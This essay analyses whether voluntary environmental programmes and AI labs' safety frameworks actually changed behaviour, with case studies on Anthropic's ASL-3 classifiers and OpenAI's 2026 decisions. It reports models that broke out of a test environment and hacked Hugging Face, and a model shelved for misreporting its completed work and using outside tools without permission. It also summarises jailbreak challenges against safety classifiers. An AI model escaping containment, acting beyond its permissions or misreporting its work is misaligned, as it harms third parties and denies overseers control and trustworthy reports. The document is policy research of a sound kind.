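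The US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme shows how this happens. In 1991 the agency asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. It wrote first to the 600 largest emitters, then to another 7,500 companies over about three years. About 1,300 agreed to take part. Companies faced no penalty for refusing or dropping out, and those that joined received certificates and good publicity.

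The agency reported that releases had halved by 1994, a year ahead of schedule. But it measured the reduction from 1988, three years before it sent the first letter, so the total included anything companies achieved in those three years. Wang's team similarly accepted evidence from the six months before the July pledge.

Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, studied 197 companies that had all joined the programme, and compared the factories that had individually committed with those that had not. This removed the difference between companies that join programmes and companies that don't. They had data on 2,034 factories, and the law required all of them to report their emissions. After allowing for each factory's past emissions, they found that dirtier factories were more likely to commit, but that committing was not associated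 with any extra reduction, so emissions fell for other reasons.

The design could hide a real effect of the programme. A parent company that had promised to cut its emissions might have made the cuts at factories that never committed individually, and those factories would then look as good as the committed ones. Xiang Bi and Madhu Khanna (not the Khanna who worked with Vidovic) also used records of which factories took part, but their comparison group included factories owned by companies that had never joined. They found that participants cut their releases significantly faster, though the effect was smaller in some tests.

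Studies of whole companies also gave conflicting results. Innes and Sam (2008) describe one that found significant reductions from the programme and another that argued the effect disappears after allowing for changes that affected every company in the same year. Researchers couldn't agree on whether the programme worked even though it had a clear numerical target, a list of named chemicals and compulsory reporting, advantages that the White House commitments lack.

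### When the dirtiest firms sign up

Selection can make a programme look either more or less effective than it is. Harrison describes a dispute over energy-saving schemes in the 1970s. Some analysts thought the schemes' effects were overestimated, because the people who joined were those who could save energy most cheaply. Others thought the effects were underestimated, because joiners had the most to gain and would have done less than everyone else without the schemes. Harrison expects overestimates to be more common in programmes like 33/50, which pay no subsidy and admit companies that have already done the work.

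The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme seems to have attracted companies of the second kind. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade body, started it in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990, only 14% of the American public had a favourable opinion of the industry. Every member had to adopt more than 100 management practices. However, one of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The codes set no targets for pollution, members assessed their own progress, and by 2000 the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

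King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared the total with what they would expect from a plant of its size in its part of the industry. Firms were more likely to belong to the industry's self-regulation programme if they were larger, better known, or polluted more than expected. King and Lenox suggest that poor performers had the most to gain from the cover membership gave them.

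Members then improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox also ran a fixed-effects model, which removes permanent differences between members and non-members by comparing each firm with itself over time. In that model the programme had no significant effect. This result depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period, because a firm that was always a member can't be compared with itself as a non-member. King and Lenox were therefore fairly confident that Responsible Care hadn't made its members improve faster than other firms, but they didn't insist that it had made them worse.

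Toxic emissions across the industry still fell by nearly half, and they fell faster after the programme began. Non-members accounted for the faster decline, while members improved at about the same rate as before. King and Lenox suggest, as one interpretation, that the programme put more pressure on the firms outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members would miss the benefit.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to remove the selection effect with instrumental variables. An instrument is something that makes a firm more likely to join but doesn't otherwise affect the outcome. In their example, pressure from regulators in New Jersey might make it worthwhile for Dow Chemical to join Responsible Care. Dow's plant in Louisiana would then belong to the programme for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. If such plants don't become cleaner than similar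 plants outside the programme, the programme probably isn't working.

In the raw data, pollution relative to plant size fell by 11.8% a year at Responsible Care members' plants and by only 2.6% a year at other plants. This advantage disappeared after Gamper-Rabindran and Finger adjusted for the plants' characteristics and for who chose to join. In some versions of the analysis, membership raised toxic air pollution relative to plant size by 7% to 9%. Their final estimate, published in 2013 from a larger sample, was that membership raised a plant's toxic pollution by 15.9%.

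This method assumes that companies don't transfer what they learn at one plant to another. If New Jersey's regulators pushed Dow to develop a cleaner process and Dow then used it in Louisiana, the instrument would affect Louisiana's pollution directly. The exact percentages are less certain than the broader finding that members did no better than similar non-members. Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008) reports a similar result from Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides's research on more than 30,000 firms, in which non-participants in voluntary environmental programmes performed 7.7% better than participants.

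Responsible Care had no real penalties and, until 2002, no outside verification. The White House commitments also lack both. The comparison is imperfect because chemical firms were trying to repair a bad reputation, while most of the July signers were already among the more careful AI companies. But Responsible Care does show that signing a pledge doesn't necessarily make a company behave even slightly better.

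### Treaties and the shallowness problem

Governments rarely face penalties for breaking treaties either, yet they mostly comply with them. In the 1990s some scholars took this as a sign that treaties work well without enforcement. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom objected in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that governments may comply because the treaties ask for very little. They defined an agreement's depth as how far it moves states from what they would have done without it, which is close to additionality. They argued that a state gains more by cheating on a deep agreement, so deep agreements need stronger enforcement. Shallow promises should therefore have high compliance even without enforcement.

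Cost only partly explains how companies scored on the White House commitments. They did best on marking content and reporting capabilities, which cost them little, and badly on protecting model weights, which can be very expensive. But no company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, even though a modest education programme would not cost much, so low scores can also come from neglect.

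A dispute over the International Monetary Fund (IMF) is the closest parallel to the problem of early and late signers. Countries that accept Article VIII of the IMF's founding agreement promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international trade. Many members put off accepting it for decades. Beth Simmons (2000) compared members that had accepted it with members that had not, and found that acceptance made a government less likely to impose restrictions, even after allowing for economic conditions.

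Jana von Stein (2005) replied that the IMF discouraged countries from signing until they had already removed their restrictions. Signing would then identify the countries that were ready to comply, and they wouldn't need to change their behaviour. Von Stein used a statistical model that allowed for unobserved reasons to sign, such as political will, and found that the commitment itself did little to constrain governments. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins (2005) disputed the model's assumptions. They matched signers with very similar non-signers and still found that signing had a meaningful effect. They also pointed out that a treaty can both select willing countries and constrain them afterwards.

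Signing the commitments could have changed what labs do even if careful labs were the first to sign. A lab's managers might sign because they care about safety, and three years later the promise might make it awkward for new managers to drop the practices it covers. To detect this effect, researchers would need to follow the lab through a period when its reasons for signing had weakened, because a comparison in the first few months would probably miss it.

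### The comparison that AI labs would need

A convincing study of the White House commitments would start by scoring the companies as they were on 20 July 2023, the day before the announcement. Wang's team have published their search scripts and sources, so other researchers could apply the same 30 indicators to that date. They would have to record when each practice began rather than when the company first wrote about it, since companies sometimes describe a practice months after starting it. They would also need to leave out points companies earn for having nothing to label.

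The next step would be to score companies that never signed, on both dates. The estimate would then be:

**Effect = change among signers − change among non-signers**

If signers' scores rose from 50% to 70% while non-signers' rose from 30% to 45%, the method economists call difference-in-differences would attribute the signers' extra 5 points of improvement to signing. This method removes the effect of any fixed gap between the groups and of changes that affect both groups equally, such as new standards for labelling images. But it assumes that without the pledge both groups would have improved by the same amount, which is doubtful if the signers' models were becoming dangerous faster.

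Few non-signers are suitable for comparison with the companies that signed. xAI and Mistral are the obvious Western candidates, but both were founded in 2023, so they have almost no record from before the pledge. Both also signed the Seoul commitments, which repeated the White House list, in May 2024, leaving a period of about ten months when they had made neither set of promises. Chinese labs such as Baidu have a longer record, but from August 2023 Chinese law required security assessments for many public AI services, so their conduct doesn't reliably show what American companies would have done without the pledge.

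Researchers can sometimes use staggered signing instead, comparing companies that have signed with those that haven't yet. The 33/50 programme sent its invitations in waves over several years, but it approached the biggest polluters first, so the waves were not random. Among the AI companies, the September signers could serve as a comparison group for only 53 days, and few labs start and finish a new safety practice in that time. Apple signed ten months later, but it didn't announce its main AI products until June 2024, so it offers very little to compare.

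Even with ideal records, there are too few labs to rule out coincidence. Suppose that four of five comparable labs sign, and the one that doesn't has the worst safety practices. If signing made no difference, the non-signer would still have a one in five chance of being the worst. Researchers usually want the chance of a coincidence to be 5% or lower. If three of six labs sign, there are 20 possible sets of three non-signers, so the chance that the non-signers take all three bottom places by coincidence is exactly 5%. For any less extreme result, the chance would be higher.

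Scoring more practices doesn't solve this. Rating 16 companies on 30 indicators gives 480 scores, but they aren't independent evidence, because one decision by a chief executive or one large safety team can raise many of a company's scores together.

Researchers can learn more from a small number of labs by comparing practices within each one, much as Vidovic and Khanna compared factories within companies. For example, the White House commitment on red-teaming covers "major public releases", so it doesn't apply to models that a lab uses only internally. If a lab's testing of its public models became more thorough after July 2023 while its testing of equally powerful internal models did not, the pledge would be one plausible reason. But customers and journalists pay more attention to public models, so the lab might have favoured them anyway. It might even have moved testers from internal models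 to public ones, in which case the comparison would count the decline in internal testing as an improvement in public testing. Distinguishing between these explanations requires records of how the lab assigned its staff and why, which labs rarely publish.

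## Tracing whether safety frameworks changed decisions inside labs

Comparing labs can't establish much because there are so few of them, but a single decision can leave a lot of evidence. Launch dates, budgets, research papers and the accounts of people who were there may all help show why a lab acted as it did. Political scientists use such evidence for process tracing, in which they take one case, write down what each explanation predicts, and check which predictions hold. The method suits safety frameworks well because a lab that publishes one has stated in advance what it will do and when.

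### Two tests for a single decision

A hoop test looks for evidence that must exist if the framework affected a decision. The carbon offset market's prior consideration rule is one such test, since it requires developers to show that they considered offset income before starting a project. The equivalent test for a lab is whether someone there mentioned the framework before the decision. Passing is weak evidence in both cases, because the developer or the lab might have made the same decision anyway.

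A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would be hard to explain unless the framework changed the decision, such as a memo in which an executive who wanted to launch in March agrees to wait because of the framework. Such evidence is rare, so failing to find it only slightly weakens the case that the framework changed the decision.

Bayes' rule shows how far each result should move someone's opinion:

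**New odds = old odds × P(evidence if the framework mattered) / P(evidence if it did not)**

Suppose you start out thinking there is a 50% chance that the framework mattered. The probabilities here are invented.

| | Chance of the evidence if the framework mattered | Chance if it did not | Your belief if you find it | Your belief if you don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop test | 0.95 | 0.60 | 61% | 11% |
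| Smoking-gun test | 0.30 | 0.03 | 91% | 42% |

You can apply the rule again for each new piece of evidence, but only if the pieces are independent. Two statements a company publishes on the same day should count as little more than one.

Five kinds of evidence are worth looking for in a lab.

| Evidence | Why it points to the framework | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Staff cited the framework before the decision | They didn't invent the reason afterwards | They may have cited it for work they already wanted to do |
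| The lab moved staff or money | Other teams had to give something up | The lab may have been growing, or reacting to an incident |
| The lab delayed a launch | Delays cost revenue | The product may not have been ready |
| The lab added a safeguard that customers did not want | Demand can't explain it | The lab may have feared lawsuits or bad press |
| Labs without the promise behaved differently | Their conduct suggests a baseline | Their models may be weaker, or their staff less worried |

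Citing the framework before the decision is a hoop test, meaning that its absence would count against the claim that the framework changed the decision, but its presence wouldn't be enough to confirm it. The other four pieces of evidence are closer to smoking guns, which strongly support the claim when found, though a determined sceptic could explain away any one of them.

### What Anthropic switched on in May 2025

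The best-documented case is AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the stricter tier of protection in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic first applied it in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4.

A model reaches the relevant capability threshold if it can "significantly assist" people with basic scientific training in making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had to apply the ASL-3 standards to any model that reached the threshold, and to any model it had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below it.

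Anthropic judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it released earlier in 2025, was far enough below the threshold not to need AI Safety Level 3 protections. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to prepare the protections for its next top model, whether or not that model turned out to need them. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had seen. Anthropic activated the protections without having determined that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and called the activation precautionary. That word can mislead, because under Anthropic's own rule, being unsure whether the model was dangerous enough was arguably sufficient to require the protections.

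The RSP set one standard for deployment and one for security. To deploy the model, Anthropic had to make it "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" its dangerous abilities and meet seven criteria, including red-teaming, monitoring and quick repair of weaknesses. For security, Anthropic had to be highly protected against most attackers who might try to steal the model's weights, but not against a government that specifically targeted the company.

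The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that monitor a conversation and block dangerous answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built them. The team wrote a list of permitted and forbidden topics, had a language model generate thousands of examples of each, and trained the classifiers on those examples. One classifier checks the user's request. Another scores the answer as the main model writes it, and can cut it off mid-sentence.

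Anthropic then invited 405 people to find a universal jailbreak, one that works for most questions on a dangerous subject, and offered a prize of up to $15,000. After more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody had got answers to all ten test questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) records that in a later public challenge, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, and four of them got past them on all eight after an average of about 50 hours of work.

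### What the safeguards cost

In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues reported that the classifiers increased the computing needed to run a model by 23.7% and the share of ordinary user requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. A service with ten million such requests a day would refuse 38,000 more of them, presumably almost all from people with no interest in weapons.

Anthropic's classifiers caused the most trouble for biologists. After the company retrained them to resist newly discovered jailbreaks, they wrongly flagged 21.5% of the harmless questions in one set of graduate-level biology problems, up from 17.9%. Customers with a legitimate need could apply for an exemption, which required manual vetting.

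Anthropic never published the exact overhead of the version that protected Claude Opus 4, and described the extra computing only as "moderate". Anthropic researchers Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) later wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the overhead of the January 2025 system had limited its deployment. Their replacement flagged 0.05% of traffic and used one-fortieth of the computing of an intermediate design, which had needed about 50% more than the older classifiers.

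Customer demand is a poor explanation for the classifiers, because few customers would pay extra for a slower model that refuses to discuss some of their work. But commercial pressure did affect how strong the safeguards were. Anthropic deployed smaller classifiers than the ones that had withstood the large tests, and aimed for fewer false alarms. It acknowledged that the deployed classifiers might be easier to beat.

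Anthropic also chose how to interpret its promise to be "robust to persistent attempts". It decided that this meant putting significant obstacles in the way of the most likely routes to a weapon, and argued that a stricter reading, such as having to block every route, would impose a burden out of proportion to the benefits. The classifiers initially covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also mentions chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. The RSP therefore gave Anthropic a strong reason to build safeguards, but let the company decide how extensive they had to be.

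On security, Anthropic added more than 100 controls. Many were standard practice at other careful companies. An employee who wanted access to the weights now needed a colleague's approval, for example, but Anthropic had already written about this kind of control in July 2023, two months before it adopted the RSP. Limits on outgoing data were more unusual. Model weights are very large files, so slowing the connection gives the company time to notice a theft. A file of one terabyte would take a little over two hours to leave at a gigabit per second and more than nine days at a hundredth of that speed. (These figures are illustrative.)

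Anthropic had also expected in its RSP that 5% to 10% of employees would need to work on security. It reported 5.2%, including "security-adjacent roles". A result so close to the bottom of the range suggests that managers were paying attention to the target, either by hiring towards it or by counting generously to reach it.

About a week before the launch, Anthropic also changed a footnote. The security standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but from 14 May 2025 it excluded all sophisticated insiders, meaning anyone who could access the systems that process the weights. The amendment is decent evidence that the policy had some force inside Anthropic, because a company that ignored its policy would have no need to amend it a week before a launch. It is also evidence that Anthropic could loosen the policy when it was too hard to meet.

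### Testimony from the people who ran the policy

This case easily passes the hoop test. Sharma and colleagues stated in January 2025 that they had done their work as part of Anthropic's RSP commitments, about four months before the company activated ASL-3, so Anthropic can't have made up the connection afterward. But their statement doesn't show whether the same researchers would have built the classifiers without the RSP.

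Holden Karnofsky thinks Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks on these subjects without something very much like its RSP. In 2023 he worked with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to develop the idea of such policies and pitch it to labs. He began advising Anthropic on its RSP about a year after the company adopted it, and took a full-time job there in January 2025.

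Karnofsky's explanation is mostly about coordination. Researchers could invent a classifier by themselves, but engineers had to build it into the products and keep its running costs low. Other staff had to handle complaints, decide who deserved an exemption and make sure that cloud companies selling the model used the same protection. They all had other priorities and disagreed about how dangerous the models were. The RSP gave them one public goal and an officer responsible for pursuing it. Karnofsky expects that without these, only some teams would have made the effort, and that the gaps would have left the models easy to jailbreak.

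Karnofsky calls this a partial success, and is unsure whether resistance to jailbreaks on a few subjects deserved so much of the company's effort. The RSP also pushed Anthropic to build up its information security work faster and to limit outgoing data. But it concentrated attention on the theft of model weights, perhaps at the expense of many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks. Staff disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought they had to stop a skilled employee with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available.

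If Karnofsky is right about the dull improvements, a list of new controls overstates how much the RSP improved security. Suppose the RSP led a team to complete ten projects to protect model weights and drop six other security projects. An outsider counting new controls would count ten, but the team would have completed only four more projects than it would have without the RSP.

Anthropic (2026) gave a similar but more positive account when it released the third version of the RSP that February. It concluded that the policy had acted as an "internal forcing function", as the company had hoped. It said it had developed its classifiers to comply with the ASL-3 standard, and had done so at reasonable cost.

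Both accounts come from people with a stake in the answer. Karnofsky helped invent these policies, ran this one, and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Karnofsky also led the 2026 rewrite, which removed the promise to pause if safeguards fell behind, and published this account the day the new version came out. Karnofsky attributes most of the old policy's effect to embarrassment and pressure from managers rather than to the threat of a pause. That may be true, but Karnofsky had a reason to want to believe it after removing the threat. Karnofsky's role in the rewrite also means that the company's verdict is hardly independent of this account.

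The admissions are more credible than the praise, because someone who only wanted to make the RSP look good would not volunteer that it may have distorted the company's security work. The story about coordination is also specific enough for others to check. Accounts from engineers who were sceptical of the RSP, saying whether they set aside their own projects for it, would be better evidence than the word of the people who ran it. So would a roadmap from 2024 showing when Anthropic had planned to introduce classifiers.

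### Rival explanations for the ASL-3 safeguards

Liability may have made the lawyers easier to persuade, but it doesn't explain the timing of the new classifiers very well. If a model had helped someone kill thousands of people in 2023 or 2024, the victims' families would surely have sued then too, and by Anthropic's own account universal jailbreaks were widely available in those years and almost anyone could use them. A fear of lawsuits would also give a company reason to guard against more common harms, whereas the classifiers covered a very narrow set of weapons questions.

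Government customers are a better explanation for the security work than for the classifiers. An agency that handles secrets would want a supplier with good security, and so would a bank. Anthropic's report lists several security certificates, including ISO 27001, which large customers often ask for. Anthropic would probably have obtained those without the RSP. Customers seem much less likely to have demanded limits on outgoing data from the systems that hold model weights.

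Of the rival explanations, the conviction of Anthropic's staff is the hardest to separate from the RSP, because the same people wrote the policy. Many of them joined the company because they were worried about dangerous AI. They might have built classifiers anyway, in which case their worry would have led to both the RSP and the safeguards. Conviction easily explains the research, but it doesn't explain as well why less worried teams cooperated, which is where Karnofsky thinks the policy mattered. Nobody from those teams has published an account.

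Anthropic might also have been responding to the danger rather than to its policy. Claude Opus 4 was better at biology, so a careful company would have protected it more with or without a policy. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day under its ordinary safeguards, after finding that the model did not come near the threshold. A company worried mainly about its reputation would have had reason to protect both models more. Treating them differently was consistent with the RSP, but a company that judged each model by its risks might well have made the same choice.

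The two explanations differ more over what Anthropic would have done next. It had reserved the right to remove the protections if Claude Opus 4 proved below the threshold. Nine months later, after a large laboratory trial, the company still had no convincing evidence that the risk was high. A company that acted only on demonstrated danger might have started to relax an expensive safeguard that annoyed its customers. Anthropic kept the classifiers and put more effort into making them cheaper. This fits a rule under which the company has to show that a model is safe enough, though worried staff might have insisted on the same thing.

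There is no sign that Anthropic delayed Claude Opus 4 to get its safeguards ready. Anthropic had started work on them early enough to avoid a delay, so the lack of one is only weak evidence that its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) didn't change its decisions.

The RSP probably explains a good part of why Anthropic was running defences against jailbreaks in its products by May 2025, despite the cost, though it probably doesn't explain why Anthropic researched them. The case that the RSP led to the security controls is weaker, because many were standard practice and at least one was an older idea.

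### Biological safeguards at other labs

OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon did something similar. OpenAI switched on extra protections against biological misuse when it launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, and Google DeepMind strengthened its safeguards for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August.

These labs don't show what Anthropic would have done without its RSP, because both had frameworks of their own with thresholds for biological weapons. Their timing is therefore not evidence that the RSP merely brought Anthropic's safeguards forward by two or three months. The three labs would have behaved alike if all their frameworks worked, or if none mattered and each lab was simply reacting to a better model. Anthropic has also said that its RSP encouraged the other two labs to adopt their frameworks, in which case the RSP might be partly responsible for their safeguards.

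A better comparison would be with labs that had no framework or only a thin one. xAI's framework was still a draft when the company released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report. The report, published the following month, described filters for requests about biological and chemical weapons. A lab can therefore have some protections without a finished framework, although filtering requests takes much less work than meeting all of Anthropic's ASL-3 standards. DeepSeek, which had published no framework, released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without external classifiers, so DeepSeek could not have protected R1 the way Anthropic protected Claude Opus 4.

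These examples are weak evidence that frameworks made a difference. DeepSeek also differs from Anthropic in country, business model and staff opinions about risk, and any of these might explain the contrast.

OpenAI also postponed an open model that summer. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the company needed time for more safety tests because weights "can't be pulled back" after release. His statement doesn't mention the Preparedness Framework, but when OpenAI released the model in August, it reported tests of whether a malicious user could train it up to the framework's "High" level of danger. The framework may still pass the hoop test, because a short public statement can leave out a reason that mattered a great deal inside the company.

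### OpenAI's decisions in the summer of 2026

In July 2026 some of OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was also developing a more powerful model called Astra. Over the next three months OpenAI made several decisions that slowed its work.

| Date | What OpenAI did | The reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the incident | Stopped research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet | The Hugging Face incident |
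| By 18 August | Paused some training for two weeks | The incident and, in one account, Astra's possible danger |
| 7 August | Slowed Astra's development and expanded testing before release | The Preparedness Framework |
| 28 September | Confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on alignment tests |

OpenAI gave two slightly different explanations for the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, cited both the incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the framework's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described the pause as following the incident and as a chance to strengthen the company's training systems.

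The details suggest that the hacking incident influenced OpenAI's decisions more than its framework did. Astra had played no part in the hacking, yet OpenAI paused training on its latest models generally. It introduced new monitoring for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that it had not classed as Critical. OpenAI also wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", so it was probably not just following that framework.

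Anthropic's behaviour supports this reading. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported on 2 September that Anthropic had temporarily stopped some of its advanced training as well. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause from the RSP six months earlier. If a lab without such a promise pauses after the same kind of scare, labs must be fairly likely to pause anyway, and OpenAI's framework can't explain much of its decision to pause.

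The framework does pass the hoop test for the slower release of Astra, because OpenAI cited it while the decision was still in progress. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. This was more than three weeks before OpenAI declared that Astra was safe enough to release.

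Some of OpenAI's actions also match the framework unusually closely. Its new monitoring covered all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which capable models used tools. Once it decided on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, it extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. The incident doesn't easily explain why OpenAI added this rule when it classified Astra, or why the rule applied only to Astra, which had not been involved in the incident. The monitoring also took a lot of computing power, roughly 20% of what the monitored work used.

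The delay could also have other explanations. At a security conference earlier that week, an OpenAI engineer said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", so some of the slowdown had begun before the announcement. The Trump administration was working on a process for testing models before release, and had briefed companies on it that week. OpenAI told the White House about the delay, which suggests it cared what officials thought. No official is known to have asked for the delay, but a company that expects the government to inspect its next model has good reason to be careful with it.

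The law also makes it harder to isolate the framework's effect than it was for Anthropic in May 2025, because SB-53 now lets California fine large developers that break their own frameworks. OpenAI (2026) responded in May with a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its legal duties, and described the Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond them. It is therefore unclear whether a court could have punished OpenAI for ignoring the Critical threshold, but its lawyers would have had trouble recommending that it take the risk.

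But OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in mid-August and gave its duties to other groups. If Karnofsky is right that a policy works through people whose job is to pursue it, dissolving the team could weaken the framework's effect on later decisions. OpenAI still classed Astra as Critical on 1 September.

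In February, Karnofsky predicted that no frontier company would slow down significantly because of a policy like this. Astra comes closest to being a counterexample. The framework probably delayed it, and probably led to tighter limits on who could use its most advanced cyber abilities. But OpenAI had not announced a release date, so outsiders can't tell how long the delay was. OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August and was preparing to release Astra at the beginning of September. A delay of a few weeks would be consistent with Karnofsky's prediction.

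### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI gave up more when it cancelled Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said OpenAI cancelled it partly because it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). Her other reason was that it was more likely to push ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. The title of Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes the company's summary.

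OpenAI didn't say which standard GPT-6.1 Astra failed. The Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks, but not for lying about a finished task. Jain compared the model with its predecessor, not with a capability threshold. OpenAI also had other internal standards by then. For GPT-6 Astra, it described an alignment evaluation that could block a model before employees used it. The most likely explanation is that GPT-6.1 Astra failed a standard of this kind.

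The framework may still have played a part. OpenAI had written that a model with Critical cyber abilities needs a very high standard of alignment and safeguards against unauthorised actions. GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable than its predecessor, so it was presumably Critical too. A model that tries to use outside tools without permission would be harder to release under those rules than under the rules for a weaker model.

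Outside pressure probably made the decision easier. Another escape like the one in July would have been a disaster for a company preparing to go public, and OpenAI signed the White House accord the day after it confirmed the cancellation. OpenAI also had a commercial reason, since customers don't want an agent that misreports its own work. None of this required OpenAI to abandon the model when it could have spent a few more weeks fixing it, but the company expected its next models to be more capable anyway, so it had less to lose by giving this one up.

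The cancellation is good evidence that safety staff at OpenAI could stop a launch that was days or weeks away, but much weaker evidence that a published commitment gave them that power. Minutes of the meeting where OpenAI rejected the model would help show whether it did. If the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews models under the Preparedness Framework, turned the model down because its safeguards were too weak for a Critical model, the framework deserves much of the credit. If managers decided that customers couldn't rely on the model, OpenAI would probably have shelved it even without a framework.

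## What happened when promises became costly

Labs rarely release the memos that would show why they made a decision. Outsiders can more easily watch what a lab does when keeping a promise starts to mean losing money, time or a lead over its rivals. Any lab will publish a report that takes little effort and delays nothing, so publishing one is little evidence that the lab felt bound by its promise. It is much better evidence if publishing the report would delay a launch and the lab publishes it anyway.

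Suppose, using invented figures, that you think there is a 50% chance that a promise constrains a lab. If keeping the promise requires a sacrifice, a lab that feels bound might keep it 70% of the time, and a lab that doesn't might keep it 20% of the time. Seeing the lab keep the promise should then raise your estimate to 78%, and seeing the lab break it should lower your estimate to 27%. If keeping the promise requires no sacrifice, both kinds of lab might keep it 95% of the time, and your estimate should stay at 50%.

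| Promise | What the lab did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023: stronger safeguards for models that might help make weapons | Ran classifiers that used extra computing and blocked some harmless questions | Kept at a cost |
| Anthropic: limits on using its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons | Gave up a Pentagon contract | Kept at a cost |
| Several labs, November 2023: government testing of models before release | Anthropic and OpenAI gave the UK's institute early access during 2024 | Kept late |
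| Google, July 2023: a report on each significant new model | Published the report on Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days after launch | Kept late |
| xAI, May 2024: a safety framework by February 2025 | Published a draft on time and a final version in August 2025 | Kept late |
| OpenAI, July 2023: 20% of its secured computing power for superalignment research | Gave the team far less, according to people who spoke to Fortune | Broken |
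| Anthropic, 2023: define the next safety level before reaching the current one | Dropped the promise in March 2025, two months before it applied | Rewritten first |
| Anthropic, 2024: protect model weights against all but a few insiders | Excluded more insiders eight days before a launch | Rewritten first |
| OpenAI, December 2023: no release of models whose remaining risk is high | Allowed itself in April 2025 to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a risky model | Rewritten first |
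| Anthropic, 2023: pause if safeguards fall behind | Removed the promise in February 2026 | Rewritten first |

### Kept at a cost

The two clearest cases both involve Anthropic. In May 2025 it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards. Early in 2026 it refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technology.

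Losing a contract is costly, so the refusal is good evidence that Anthropic was serious about its limits. It is weaker evidence that publishing the limits led to the refusal, because managers who object to autonomous weapons might have refused anyway. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually reversed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026, and Anthropic's limits were what remained after that retreat. A lab also can't always tell whether customers respect its limits. When journalists asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he did not know how the military had used the company's system. He maintained that the use didn't violate the company's limits, because a human had made the final decision.

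### Kept late

The promise of government testing came out of the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The UK published a chair's statement in which governments and companies recognised that both had a part in testing new models before and after release. The statement set no start date and did not define what access a lab had to give. By the following April, only one of four developers had given the UK's AI Safety Institute the access it expected. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before deployment was a nice idea but very difficult to implement.

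Anthropic then gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launching it in June 2024, and OpenAI gave British and American testers early access to o1 before its full release that December. The promise may have worked slowly, but other factors could explain both the delay and the eventual access. The UK institute was new in November 2023 and needed time to hire testers, and by late 2024 both labs also had testing agreements with its American counterpart. The longer a lab takes to keep a promise, the more time other causes have had to produce the same behaviour. Early access still did not become automatic. Time reported in August 2025 that Google had given the institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it, and 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking its promise.

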